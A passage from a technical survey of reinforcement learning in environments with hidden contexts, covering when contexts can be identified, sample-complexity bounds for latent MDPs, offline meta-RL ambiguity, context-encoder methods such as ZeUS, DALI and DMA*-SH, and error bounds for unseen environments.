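They note that this combines two claims. The $k$ transitions must contain enough information to distinguish the contexts, and the encoder must extract it. If the encoder fails, more training or a better network can help, but no network can recover information that the transitions lack. To check the second claim, they trained networks on their simulated tasks and found that the networks could learn to infer the context.

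As stated, the assumption holds for any bounded range of contexts if $\epsilon_c$ is large enough, so it is useful only when $\epsilon_c$ is small. It can't hold with certainty when the dynamics are random, because a dry floor can produce a run of failed presses by chance. It also doesn't specify how the agent chooses its $k$ actions.

### One press, seventeen presses or a million tries

Swapped wiring is the easy case to identify, because one successful press from cell 3 reveals it. If 20% of presses fail, three presses include at least one success with probability $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$.

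A slippery floor takes longer to identify because no single press can show for certain whether the floor is wet or dry. Suppose again that 10% of presses fail on a dry floor and 60% on a wet one, and that both floors are equally common. The robot's best guess is "wet" if more than about 31% of its presses have failed. The table assumes that the robot never presses towards an end wall, where it would not move on either floor.

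| Presses | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 17 | 0.8% |

On a dry floor, the robot reaches the goal from cell 3 after 2.2 presses on average, so it would have to walk back and forth on purpose to make 17 presses. If the two failure rates were 20% and 25%, it would need about 1,500 presses to bring the error down to 1%. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of presses needed.

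In the hardest case, the instances differ only in a secret sequence of actions. For example, each room might have four buttons and a door that opens only after the room's own sequence of ten presses. A wrong sequence has no visible effect, so each failed try rules out just one of the $4^{10}$ (about a million) possibilities. A robot in a new room therefore needs more than 500,000 tries on average, even with a perfect encoder. The number of tries grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so the assumption holds only for a value of $k$ that is too large to be practical.

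### Latent MDPs and their worst case

Sodhani and colleagues assume that the agent can identify the context. Other researchers have studied how many episodes an agent needs when it has to learn the contexts from scratch. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, consider $M$ MDPs with the same states and actions. At the start of each episode the environment draws MDP $m$ with probability $w_m$ and keeps the choice hidden. The agent sees the states and rewards, and it looks for a policy with memory that maximises

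$$V(\pi) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_m\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The agent has to learn over many episodes what the $M$ MDPs are like, and work out within each episode which one it is in. Every later episode draws from the same $M$ contexts, so the theory covers no contexts outside the training set.

Kwon and colleagues prove that some latent MDPs require at least on the order of

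$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Their proof also uses a secret sequence, but here the sequence stays the same from one episode to the next, and the hidden context conceals the agent's progress. The table shows the construction for three equally likely rooms. Each step has its own secret button, and a press that does not "continue" sends the agent to a dead end.

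| Room | First press | Second press | Third press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the secret button continues | Only the secret button continues | The secret button earns 1 |
| 2 | Every button continues | Every button except the secret one continues | No reward |
| 3 | Every button except the secret one continues | Only the secret button continues | No reward |

Whichever button the agent presses first, it continues in two of the three rooms, and whichever it presses second, it continues in one. So the agent cannot learn from reaching the dead end whether it pressed the right button. All wrong sequences produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the agent can only try one sequence after another. With ten rooms and four buttons, there are again about a million sequences. Replacing each step with a small tree of states raises the number of effective choices per step from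 $A$ to about $SA/M$, and making the final reward noisy adds the factor $1/\epsilon^2$.

The bound is exponential in the number of contexts, but not in the length of an episode when the number of contexts is fixed.

The difficulty disappears if someone tells the agent after each episode which room it was in. In room 1, a dead end then shows that the last button was wrong. With ten rooms and four buttons, the agent can find the whole sequence in at most 31 visits to room 1, which take about 310 episodes on average. Kwon and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their algorithm keeps separate transition counts for each context and gives a bonus, when planning, to actions it has rarely tried in that context. Its total regret over $K$ episodes is at most about

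$$HS\sqrt{MA \cdot HK},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The average loss per episode therefore falls below $\epsilon$ after roughly $H^3S^2MA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The bound compares the agent with the best policy that its planning routine can find, and finding an exactly optimal policy is computationally hard even for a known latent MDP.

Only the training data are labeled with the context, so the agent still has to act without knowing it during an episode. These labels are easy to supply in a simulator, where the experimenter sets the friction, but a website's operators may never learn what kind of visitor they had.

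### Separation between contexts

An agent without context labels may be able to infer them by the end of each episode if the contexts differ enough. Kwon and colleagues assume that any two contexts differ by at least $\delta$ in their probabilities of next states and rewards, for every action in every state. With long enough episodes and a good initial model of each context, the agent then achieves the same regret bound as with labels.

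The initial model matters in practice. On random problems with seven contexts, the algorithm did as well without labels as with them when it started from a good model, but it converged to a wrong model and a worse policy when it started from a random one. Kwon and colleagues also give a method for finding a good initial model, but it requires further assumptions. On problems with three contexts and seven states, this method used a million four-step episodes and failed when $\delta$ was below 0.2.

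Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, remove the need for an initial model and find almost exactly how long episodes must be. They measure $\delta$ by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two contexts give to any event. For the dry and wet floors it is 0.5. They show that after $n$ transitions, the most likely context is the wrong one with probability at most

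$$M \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2 n}{2}\right).$$

For the two floors, this guarantees an error below 1% after 43 presses, though an exact calculation shows that 17 are enough. To learn from a polynomial number of episodes, each episode must last at least about $\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2$ steps, and slightly longer episodes suffice.

The proof that shorter episodes are not enough starts with a hard latent MDP, splits each context into many variants and gives each variant its own random signal. Any two variants differ by $\delta$, so the new problem is separated. But averaged over the variants of each original context, a short run of signals has almost the same distribution for every original context, so the original problem remains hard.

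Even when the first $N$ steps always reveal the context with certainty, efficient learning can require longer episodes. Episodes of $2N$ steps are long enough, but if they are $n$ steps shorter than that, the agent may need on the order of $A^{n-1}$ episodes. The analysis requires that the steps remaining after identification be able to distinguish the contexts a second time.

Separation doesn't make planning easy either. Chen and colleagues' planner considers all histories until the context is clear, then follows the best policy for the most likely context. For two contexts, ten state-action pairs, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound on its running time includes a factor of about $10^{24}$. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no planner for general separated problems can do much better in the worst case.

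### Learning without labels or separation

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) proved that an agent can learn any latent MDP with a small number of contexts, which the 2021 paper had left as an open question.

Identifying hidden contexts requires statistics over several steps of the same episode. If half the corridors have swapped wiring, button A leads right half the time, just as it does in a single corridor where each press goes left or right at random. Two presses of A in the same episode distinguish these cases, because they always go the same way under hidden wiring but only half the time in the random corridor. Kwon and colleagues show that for $M$ contexts, the joint outcomes at up to $2M-1$ steps are enough, which means three steps for two contexts.

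Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data so far. It looks for a memoryless policy for which two of these models predict different results, then collects data that could rule one of them out. It collects this data by running pieces of earlier test policies one after another, with random actions between some of them. When no memoryless policy can distinguish the remaining models, their predictions are also nearly the same for every policy with memory, so the agent can plan with any of these models.

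The number of episodes is at most about

$$(M^4S^6A^4H^7)^{2M-1}\,\frac{M^4H^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. It is polynomial in everything except $M$, and the 2021 lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in $M$. The actual values are enormous. For the corridor with two wirings and ten-step episodes, the first factor alone exceeds $10^{40}$.

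### Hidden contexts and camera images together

These bounds depend on the number of states, so they are useless if every camera image is a state. The block MDP algorithms avoid depending on the number of images, but they need each image to be a Markov state, which it isn't when the context is hidden. Treating the whole history as the state would restore the Markov property, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

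No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to guarantee efficient learning with both hidden contexts and block MDP observations. The nearest results each leave out part of the problem:

- Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, prove that four consecutive observations determine the probabilities of a changing hidden context, up to a relabelling of the contexts. Like the theorem behind the world model DALI, this concerns short windows of experience. It assumes that the context affects the dynamics strongly enough and that the agent sees the state, and it doesn't bound the amount of data needed. One of the four observations also comes after the moment in question.
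- *C-IDS* (2026) covers agents with a hidden context and partial observations, and proves that their average loss shrinks towards zero. It leaves camera images to future work.
- *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns medical treatments that adapt to the patient, allows hidden contexts and a finite set of observations. The number of sampled contexts its theorem requires grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

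A 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues has a bound that depends on the rank of the transition matrix and the size of the model class, rather than on the number of states. This makes it more applicable to images than its setting suggests. If we treat the images in a block MDP as states, the rank is at most the number of latent states, because an image affects what comes next only through its latent state. The bound therefore does not grow directly with the number of images. But the model class must include the exact distribution of images in every context, and the contexts must be separated under every policy. The algorithm also has to search the whole class for the best combination of model and policy, and the theorem provides no efficient method for this search.

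### Policies that never find out

What an agent can learn about its context depends on its actions. If a robot in cell 1 of a standard corridor keeps pressing B, it stays there whether or not the presses work, so no number of presses gives it information about the floor. Strong separation excludes such cases by requiring every action in every state to be informative, a requirement that even the corridor does not meet.

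An agent can also do its task well enough without ever learning the context. Suppose a third button, C, calls a cart that takes the robot to the goal in ten steps under either wiring. A robot that settles on C always reaches the goal but never learns the wiring, although trying A first would get it there in three presses on average. In this corridor, the identifiability assumption holds with $k = 1$ if the robot presses A, but fails for every $k$ if it only presses C.

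Chen and colleagues also prove a result for contexts that are separated under an optimal policy but not under every policy. The agent must then know an exploration policy in advance that reveals the differences. The bound on the number of episodes grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ when every policy separates the contexts.

### Recognising the policy instead of the context

An agent that learns from recorded data cannot choose informative actions. Suppose the logs come from trained robots that walk straight to the goal, always pressing A in the standard corridor and always pressing B in the swapped one. An encoder can separate these logs perfectly by which button was pressed, without learning what the buttons do. It may then assign any robot that presses A to the standard corridor, even if pressing A moves it left.

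Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem MDP ambiguity. Logs from two instances are ambiguous if a single MDP could have produced both under two different policies. Here, a corridor in which both buttons lead right could have produced both sets of logs. Even infinite data from the same robots would not resolve the ambiguity.

They also give a sufficient condition for avoiding it. Every pair of instances must differ in rewards or transitions at some state and action that appears in both instances' logs. The robots' logs fail this condition because A appears only in the standard corridor and B only in the swapped one.

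One remedy is to run every policy in every instance, which requires new data. The robot that always presses A would then move left in the swapped corridor, and the difference would appear in the logs. If the instances differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, copying a recorded trajectory and replacing its rewards with those another instance would give is enough.

Dorfman and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent must find a goal hidden on a semicircle. The logs came from agents that had each learned to reach one goal. With the replaced rewards, the new agent searched along the semicircle in its first episode and went straight to the goal in its second, a strategy that differed from the behaviour in the logs. Without them, it inferred that the goal was at the first point it visited on the semicircle.

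The remedies mattered in the four of seven tasks where trained agents rarely visit the same informative states. They made little difference in the other three, such as navigation in an unknown wind, where almost every step is informative. More varied logs also helped. On a version of the semicircle task with a simulated four-legged body, the average return was 172 when the recorded episodes started from many positions and 99 when they all started from one.

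*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the encoder instead, training it to ignore differences that come from the recorded policy. This can help when the logs contain other evidence of the context. But the two robots' logs differ only in the choice of button, so an encoder that ignored it could not distinguish the wirings.

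An agent that does not try to infer the context will draw the wrong conclusion from the same logs. In the combined logs, A always leads right, but in a corridor with unknown wiring it does so only half the time. The logs are misleading because the robots' actions depended on a context that was not recorded. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that in such cases the data alone do not determine the rewards an agent should expect. Its solution uses proxy variables, recorded quantities related to the hidden context, and works only if they contain enough information about it. In the corridor, a record of which electrician did the wiring might serve as a proxy.

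## Learning to represent the context from experience

Training data usually doesn't include the true context, but an encoder can learn to represent it through prediction. If predicting the result of pressing button A requires information about the wiring, then training a model to predict the next state pushes that information into its context code, a short list of numbers that represents the context.

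Two methods from 2020 and 2021, now mainly of historical interest, also require the distance between two environments' codes to match the difference between their dynamics. Two newer methods drop this requirement. The latest, from 2026, is based on the argument that codes that vary smoothly with the context can fail to separate cases needing opposite actions.

### A code for each labelled environment

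Zhang and colleagues built a learner for their hidden-parameter block MDP. It receives camera images, each labeled with the training environment it came from. An encoder turns each image into a state code $s$, and a lookup table $\psi$ stores 100 adjustable numbers for each label $I$. A dynamics model $\hat T$ predicts the next state code from the current one, the action and the label's numbers. All environments share the model's other weights, so if one pole is heavier than another, the difference has to be encoded in the label's numbers.

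The distance loss takes one recorded state from each of two environments:

$$\Big(\|\psi(I_1)-\psi(I_2)\| - W_2\big(\hat T(s_1,\pi(s_1),\psi(I_1)),\; \hat T(s_2,\pi(s_2),\psi(I_2))\big)\Big)^2.$$

As in DBC, the predictions are Gaussian, so $W_2$ has a simple formula, and training holds the $W_2$ term fixed as a target. A second loss trains $\hat T$ to predict the codes of the recorded next states.

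The loss differs from the definition it is based on in two ways. The definition takes the largest difference over all states and actions, which is infeasible to compute, so the loss averages over recorded data. The definition also compares the two environments at the same state and action, but the loss as printed uses a different state from each. Suppose two corridors are identical, and the robot is in cell 2 of one and cell 4 of the other. The predicted next cells then differ, so the loss pushes the corridors' codes apart even though the corridors are the same.

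For each family of simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues made eight instances, A to H, ordered by the parameter that varied, such as the mass of a pole. They trained on B, C, F and G, then tested interpolation on D and E and extrapolation on A and H. With ten seeds and about 3.2 million training steps in total, their method outperformed three multi-task methods and DeepMDP trained on pooled data, and its lead was larger on the unseen instances. Label codes without the distance loss did not always help.

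This is weaker evidence about hidden contexts than it looks. An unseen instance has no entry in the lookup table, so in the zero-shot tests the agent used the average of its training codes. It therefore used the same code for the lightest and heaviest poles, so its success with them can't come from telling them apart. Perhaps the distance loss improved the parts of the network that all instances share. In a family where half the corridors have swapped wires, the average code would match neither kind of corridor.

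The agent can find a suitable code if it can first collect data in the new instance. Zhang and colleagues froze the dynamics model and adjusted only the code. The model's error over 100 predicted steps fell much faster when training had included the distance loss. They also added the loss to PEARL, a meta-reinforcement learning method that infers a code from transitions, and gave it 100 steps to adapt. With the loss, PEARL reached a target reward sooner on Cartpole and on a walking task with varying foot sizes, but the gains on most other tasks were small.

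### ZeUS reads the code from recent transitions

Sodhani and colleagues removed the label with ZeUS (Zero-shot adaptation to Unknown Systems), whose context encoder $\psi$ takes the agent's last five transitions as input. It encodes each transition separately and combines the results, for instance by adding or averaging them. This suits a fixed context, since the order of the transitions then carries no information.

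During training, ZeUS draws two recorded histories $H_1$ and $H_2$ without knowing whether they come from the same context. Its loss has three parts:

1. The distance between $\psi(H_1)$ and $\psi(H_2)$ should match an estimate of how much the two contexts differ in rewards and next states.
2. A dynamics model that receives the context code should predict the next state code.
3. A reward model that receives the context code should predict the reward.

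The estimate in the first part comes from the models in the other two, which makes the distance loss circular. If every history had the same code, the models would make the same predictions for both contexts, the estimated difference would be zero, and the distance loss would be minimized. Only the prediction losses discourage this, and they would hardly do so in an environment where knowing the context barely improves prediction.

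At test time, the policy receives the code of the current image and the context code, which the encoder recomputes as new transitions arrive. No weights change. The agent can therefore respond to a new context within a few steps, which the lookup table could not do. But five steps may be too few if the dynamics are noisy. In the corridor, after five presses, the agent still has an 8.4% chance of confusing a floor where 10% of presses fail with one where 60% fail.

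Sodhani and colleagues tested ZeUS on four families with varying dynamics and two with varying rewards. It outperformed the other methods overall, including one whose encoder learned from the true parameter values. Removing the distance loss hurt performance in unseen instances. In the Cheetah family, the loss also raised the rank correlation between distances among codes and differences in torso length from 0.23 to 0.60. The codes followed torso length only moderately well, but the agent never received it.

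As the paper lists the values, four of the eight torso lengths in the Cheetah extrapolation test fall within the training range of 0.6 to 1.5, so those four do not test extrapolation. Three of them (1.25, 1.4 and 1.5) are training lengths.

When the Cheetah had to match a target speed, every method did worse as the target moved away from the training speeds, though ZeUS still outperformed the others. Sodhani and colleagues expected this decline because their theory covers only contexts close to those seen in training.

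### DALI adds a context encoder to a world model

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and trains its policy on episodes that this model imagines. It has a recurrent memory, so it can in principle work out the strength of gravity by itself. But the memory has limited room and must also keep track of everything else. The method in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, called DALI, gives this job to a separate encoder $g$, which turns the last $K$ observations and actions into a context code $u_t$. The main loss is the error in predicting the next observation:

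$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, u_t)\big\|^2.$$

An optional second loss trains a linear function of the context code to predict part of the world model's code, and vice versa. This discourages the encoder from giving every history the same code. DALI has no loss on the distance between codes.

The world model can use the context code in two ways. "Shallow" integration adds it only to the input of the network that encodes observations. "Deep" integration gives it to the recurrent memory, the predictors and the policy, so that network gets it only through the memory. Shallow integration worked consistently well, and all the main results use it. At test time, the context encoder keeps computing the code from the latest window, and no weights change.

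#### How long must the window be?

According to a theorem in the paper, a window of order $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ transitions is long enough for the code to capture all but a fraction $\delta$ of the information about the context. Here $\lambda$ measures how quickly the influence of the process's past fades. In the paper's example, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the window is about 64 steps in an episode of 1,000.

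The main premises are these:

- **Mixing.** Events far apart in time are almost independent, and the remaining dependence shrinks exponentially with the gap.
- **Exploration.** The policy acts so that the evidence distinguishing any two contexts grows in proportion to the length of the window. A robot that always calls the cart to take it to the goal violates this, because it never learns the wiring.
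- **Smoothness.** A small change in the parameter causes only a small change in the transition probabilities.
- **Noisy states.** Each observation is the true state plus Gaussian noise, which rules out ordinary camera images.

Mixing can hold only within a given context, not across the whole family, because the first successful press reveals the wiring and so helps predict the result of the thousandth. The printed definition doesn't make this distinction, although the proof depends on it.

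Stating the bound as a "fraction" of the information is also a problem for continuous parameters, because the theorem measures that information by differential entropy, which depends on the units. If string lengths are spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.45 metres, their entropy is $\ln 0.3$, or about $-1.2$ nats. A constant code carries zero information, so it satisfies a bound of 99% of that negative number. In centimetres the entropy is $\ln 30$, about 3.4 nats, and the same bound is demanding. The proof avoids the problem by replacing the continuous range with a finite number of points, and the result makes better sense for contexts that take finitely many values.

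A second part of the theorem guarantees that DALI's memory holds at least as much information about the context as DreamerV3's, up to a small error, but not that it holds more. The theorem also assumes deep integration and doesn't cover returns. It supports the idea that a short window can be enough, but it doesn't explain the scores below.

#### A ball, a cup and a very short string

The experiments used two tasks from CARL. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup, and gravity and string length vary between instances. In Walker, gravity and motor strength vary. The table shows extrapolation scores, on a scale where good performance is close to 1. The scores in the first row are derived from the relative gains the paper reports.

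| Agent | Ball-in-Cup, numerical input | Ball-in-Cup, images | Walker, numerical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without the context | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True context, shallow | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| True context, deep | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| DALI | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

DALI's gains over DreamerV3 on Ball-in-Cup were 88% and 96%, but absolute scores were low for contexts outside the training range. The best agent scored 0.37 there, while every agent scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the range. A randomly chosen DALI run also beat a randomly chosen DreamerV3 run only moderately more often than the 50% expected by chance.

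Some of this failure may be unavoidable, as with the altered pendulums. Training used string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45 and gravity from 4.9 to 14.7, while the tests included string lengths as low as 0.03 and gravity as low as 0.98.

An agent given the true context sometimes scored higher than DALI. With images, it scored 0.777 to DALI's 0.758 on Walker in extrapolation, and 0.625 to 0.603 on Ball-in-Cup when one parameter was inside its training range and the other outside. The optional loss helped on Ball-in-Cup but mostly hurt on Walker. The table shows the better version for each task, but a user with a new task would not know in advance which to choose.

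To see what the code represented, the experimenters changed one of its eight numbers and had the world model predict the motion of a freely swinging ball. In the prediction, the ball moved as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger. So the encoder had not given each physical parameter its own number, even though the code had enough numbers for that.

### DMA\*-SH lets the context generate weights

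Benad and colleagues, a group that overlaps with DALI's, designed DMA\*-SH for contexts that change the effect of an action abruptly, such as reversed motors. The name stands for "dynamics model-aligned, shared hypernetwork". A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder reads a window of recent states, actions and changes of state. During training, it sees some of these replaced by zeros, so it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.
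2. It produces a code $z$ of eight numbers in two groups of four. The numbers in each group are positive and add up to 1.
3. A hypernetwork turns $z$ into the weights of a small adapter.
4. The dynamics model, the policy and the value function each insert an adapter with these same weights before their last layer.

If $x$ is the list of features that reaches the adapter, the next layer receives

$$x + W_2(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(z)\,x\big),$$

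where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only the error in predicting the next change of state trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. The reward trains the rest of the policy and the value function, which have to make do with an adapter built for prediction. At test time the agent runs the encoder, the hypernetwork and the policy. The adapter's weights change as the code changes, but no learning takes place.

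#### Multiplying instead of adding

Most methods append the context code to the state. Benad and colleagues prove that this limits what a network can represent. Suppose the correct output is the product $s \cdot z$ of a state variable and a context variable. A ReLU network that receives $s$ and $z$ as inputs computes a function made of flat pieces, and no finite number of flat pieces reproduces a curved surface exactly. An adapter can compute the product exactly because it can multiply $s$ by a weight that depends on $z$.

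Reversed motors seem to call for just such a product, with $z = 1$ for normal motors and $z = -1$ for reversed ones. But the proof needs $z$ to vary continuously. If it takes only these two values and $s$ lies between $-1$ and 1, then

$$s \cdot z = |s + z| - 1,$$

and a ReLU network can compute the right-hand side with two units. So appending the context is no obstacle to representing a simple reversal. Benad and colleagues argue that in practice the encoder's estimates are noisy, and that a network with appended inputs is then more likely to switch to the wrong behaviour. That is plausible, but it is a claim about learning, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

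#### Which ingredient helped?

The table gives the scaled scores on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, pooled over training and unseen contexts.

| Method | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True context, appended to the state | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True context, generates some weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Inferred code, appended (DMA) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| The same with a Gaussian prior (DMA-Pearl) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
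| Inferred code with masking and normalisation (DMA\*) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DMA\* with the shared hypernetwork (DMA\*-SH) | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On the non-overlapping tasks, masking and normalisation added 0.03 and the shared hypernetwork another 0.05. DMA\*-SH also beat both agents that received the true context. In contexts outside the training range, it did 11.5% better on average than the agent with the true context appended, and 4.6% better than the agent that used it to generate weights. On the overlapping tasks, DMA\*-SH had no clear advantage over the best alternatives. On Ball-in-Cup, the agent with the true context appended did better, with a return of 924 against 890 for DMA\*-SH.

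Sharing one hypernetwork among the dynamics model, the policy and the value function also helped. When Benad and colleagues gave each its own, so that the reward could shape the last two, the agent learned more slowly and earned lower returns. The shared version takes longer to run than plain DMA, training 79% more slowly, but it is faster than the method that generates weights from the true context.

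### Should similar contexts have similar codes?

The two older methods require environments with similar codes to behave similarly. Sodhani and colleagues point out that this requirement excludes no environments, because the agent can choose its own codes. Even two environments with swapped wiring meet it, but their codes must be far apart because the two wirings lead to very different places.

The trouble is that similar dynamics can still call for opposite actions. Take four corridors, in which either 10% or 80% of presses fail and the wiring is either standard or swapped. Away from the walls, the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes of a press in two of these corridors equals the difference in how far A moves the robot on average. A single number can therefore serve as a perfect code:

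| Corridor | Code (average movement to the right from A) | Best button |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wiring, 10% fail | 0.9 | A |
| Standard wiring, 80% fail | 0.2 | A |
| Swapped wiring, 80% fail | −0.2 | B |
| Swapped wiring, 10% fail | −0.9 | B |

The two slippery corridors need different buttons but are only 0.4 apart, closer than the two with standard wiring, which are 0.7 apart and need the same button. An error of 0.3 in the code is harmless on the firm floors, but on a slippery floor it can make the robot choose the wrong button. Although each press makes little difference, the right button takes the robot from cell 3 to the goal in 10 presses on average, and the wrong one never gets it there.

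The distance loss therefore keeps incompatible contexts distinct, but it uses much of the code's range to represent slipperiness, which is irrelevant to the choice of button. This leaves little distance between the codes for the slippery corridors, where the choice is easy to get wrong. A code designed for control would prioritize separating the wirings.

A smooth policy can also cause problems. Suppose the robot has a joystick instead of buttons. It pushes with a force between −1 and 1, and swapped wiring reverses the push. A code of 1 means standard wiring and −1 means swapped, and a smooth policy might push with a force equal to the code. Before the robot has moved, an encoder with no evidence about the wiring gives a code of 0. The robot then doesn't push, so it gets no information about the wiring and the code stays at 0. A full push in either direction would have been better than the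 average of the two. A policy that jumps from −1 to 1 at some code value avoids this problem, but a network has to approximate the jump with a steep slope, where small errors in the code cause large changes in the push.

Benad and colleagues describe the same tension in terms of evidence. A few transitions are enough to detect reversed motors, where a mistake is disastrous. A small change in mass is hard to detect, but a mistake about it hardly matters. An encoder therefore has the best chance of being certain in the cases where smooth treatment is most dangerous.

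Their experiments give only partial support to the case against smoothness. DMA-Pearl pulls all codes towards a single Gaussian cloud, and Benad and colleagues blame this smooth prior for its weak results on the non-overlapping tasks. But DMA-Pearl scored 0.73 there and plain DMA, which has no such prior, scored 0.72, so the prior seems to have done no harm on average. DMA-Pearl also lacks the other parts of DMA\*-SH's design, including the hypernetwork. The comparison includes no method with a distance loss, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sodhani and colleagues tried reversed or swapped motors, so how much a distance loss would hurt on such tasks is still unknown.

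### Why an inferred code can beat the true parameter

A code computed from experience can't contain more information about the context than the context itself. So when an agent with an inferred code does better than one given the true context, the reason must be the form of the information, how the network uses it, or something else the encoder picks up.

Ball-in-Cup shows how the form can matter. For small swings, the time a ball takes to swing back and forth depends only on gravity divided by string length. Over DALI's training ranges, this ratio runs from about 11 to 98. If gravity rises to 19.6 with a string length of 0.3, gravity is well outside its training range, and an agent that receives the raw value gets an input it has never seen. But the ratio is about 65, which is within the training range. An encoder that has learned to recognise the timing of the swing would therefore produce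 a familiar code, and the policy could use some of what it learned in training. The code examined in DALI's experiments did mix gravity and string length, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The ratio also doesn't capture everything the policy needs, since stronger gravity changes the force the agent must apply.

Limiting the code's range offers cruder protection. In DMA\*-SH, every number in the code lies between 0 and 1, however unusual the environment is. The policy may then respond to a floor more slippery than any in training as it would to the most slippery one it trained on, which is right if the robot should press A on both.

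The comparisons also change more than the source of the context. DMA\*-SH uses its code to generate weights, and the agent with the appended context doesn't, so part of the gap between their scores of 0.80 and 0.74 comes from the architecture. The agent that generates weights from the true context is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.77, but its policy and value function don't share a hypernetwork with a dynamics model. Giving the true context to DMA\*-SH's hypernetwork would isolate the effect of inferring it. DALI's encoder gives the agent another representation of its recent observations, which may help with more than the context.

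### When less information gives better returns

Benad and colleagues estimated how much information each agent's code contained about the true context. The DMA\*-SH agent achieved higher returns than the simpler versions, even though its code contained less of this information.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of floor and two possible wirings, and all 40 combinations are equally likely. A code that identifies the combination carries 5.3 bits, but the robot needs only the 1 bit that identifies the wiring to choose a button. The other 4.3 bits are a burden because the policy has to learn from limited experience to ignore them.

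DMA\*-SH's codes showed this pattern in a simple task with two hidden parameters, the mass of a body and whether its motor is reversed. The codes for different masses overlapped more than in the simpler versions, while the codes for normal and reversed motors stayed separate. Benad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance of the policy gradient, the noisy estimate of how to improve the policy, and show that this limit falls as the codes become less spread out. An agent with tighter codes may therefore get steadier updates, as long as the codes still separate the cases that matter.

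The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. A smaller upper bound on the variance doesn't mean that the variance itself fell. The measure of spread also depends on the scale of the code, and DMA\* and DMA\*-SH restrict every number in the code to between 0 and 1, while plain DMA does not. Part of the drop in spread from DMA to DMA\* therefore comes from the change of scale. The further drop from DMA\* to DMA\*-SH is better evidence, since both use the same scale.

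It is also unclear why the code should discard the details the task doesn't need. The prediction loss favors keeping the mass, because a heavier body moves differently under the same force. The compression must come from other parts of the design, such as the masking, the limits on the code and the small shared adapter, and none of these depends on what the task rewards. The details lost in this benchmark happened to matter little for control, but a task that required careful throwing might need the mass.

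The opposite failure occurs when the context changes only the reward, because an encoder trained only on the dynamics then gets no signal to represent the context. Benad and colleagues list contexts that alter rewards as a likely weakness and suggest a second hypernetwork for them. ZeUS has a reward loss and could adapt to a new target speed.

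## How much performance is guaranteed in an unseen environment

Good results in a few test environments don't rule out failure in the next one. Several papers therefore prove bounds on how far an agent's values or returns can be off in an unseen environment. Most of these bounds add up the errors an agent can make in one step, then multiply the total by a factor that grows with how far ahead the agent looks.

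### How small errors build up

Suppose an agent groups observations with a function $\phi$ and plans in a model of the groups. For each group and action, the model gives a reward and the probabilities of the next group. In the new instance, let $e_R$ be the largest gap between a true reward and the model's reward. Let $e_P$ be the largest gap between the true and modelled probabilities, where each gap is the sum of the absolute differences over all next groups. If the model predicts that 90% of presses work and only 88% do, then $e_P = 0.04$, because the model's probability is 0.02 too high for success and 0.02 too low for failure.

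Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the true optimal value of an action and the value the model assigns to it. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and

$$\Delta \le e_R + \gamma\, e_P\, \frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma \Delta.$$

The first term is the error in the immediate reward. The second arises because the model sends a probability mass of $e_P/2$ to the wrong groups, and each misplaced unit can cost at most the whole range of values. The third covers the remaining mass: even if the model predicts the right next group, its value for that group may be wrong by up to $\Delta$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

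$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(e_R + \gamma\, e_P\, \frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The bound multiplies a reward error by 100 because the agent can make it at every step. It multiplies a transition error by 4,950 because each such error can also affect every later step.

The agent's return can fall short of the best possible policy's by up to twice this bound, because the model's estimate of return can be too low for the best policy and too high for the agent's own policy, each by as much as the bound.

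In a family with hidden contexts, the transition error has three sources. Suppose the agent uses a model built for context $\theta_i$ in an instance with context $\theta_j$. By the triangle inequality,

$$e_P \le \epsilon_T + \epsilon_\theta + \|\theta_i - \theta_j\|.$$

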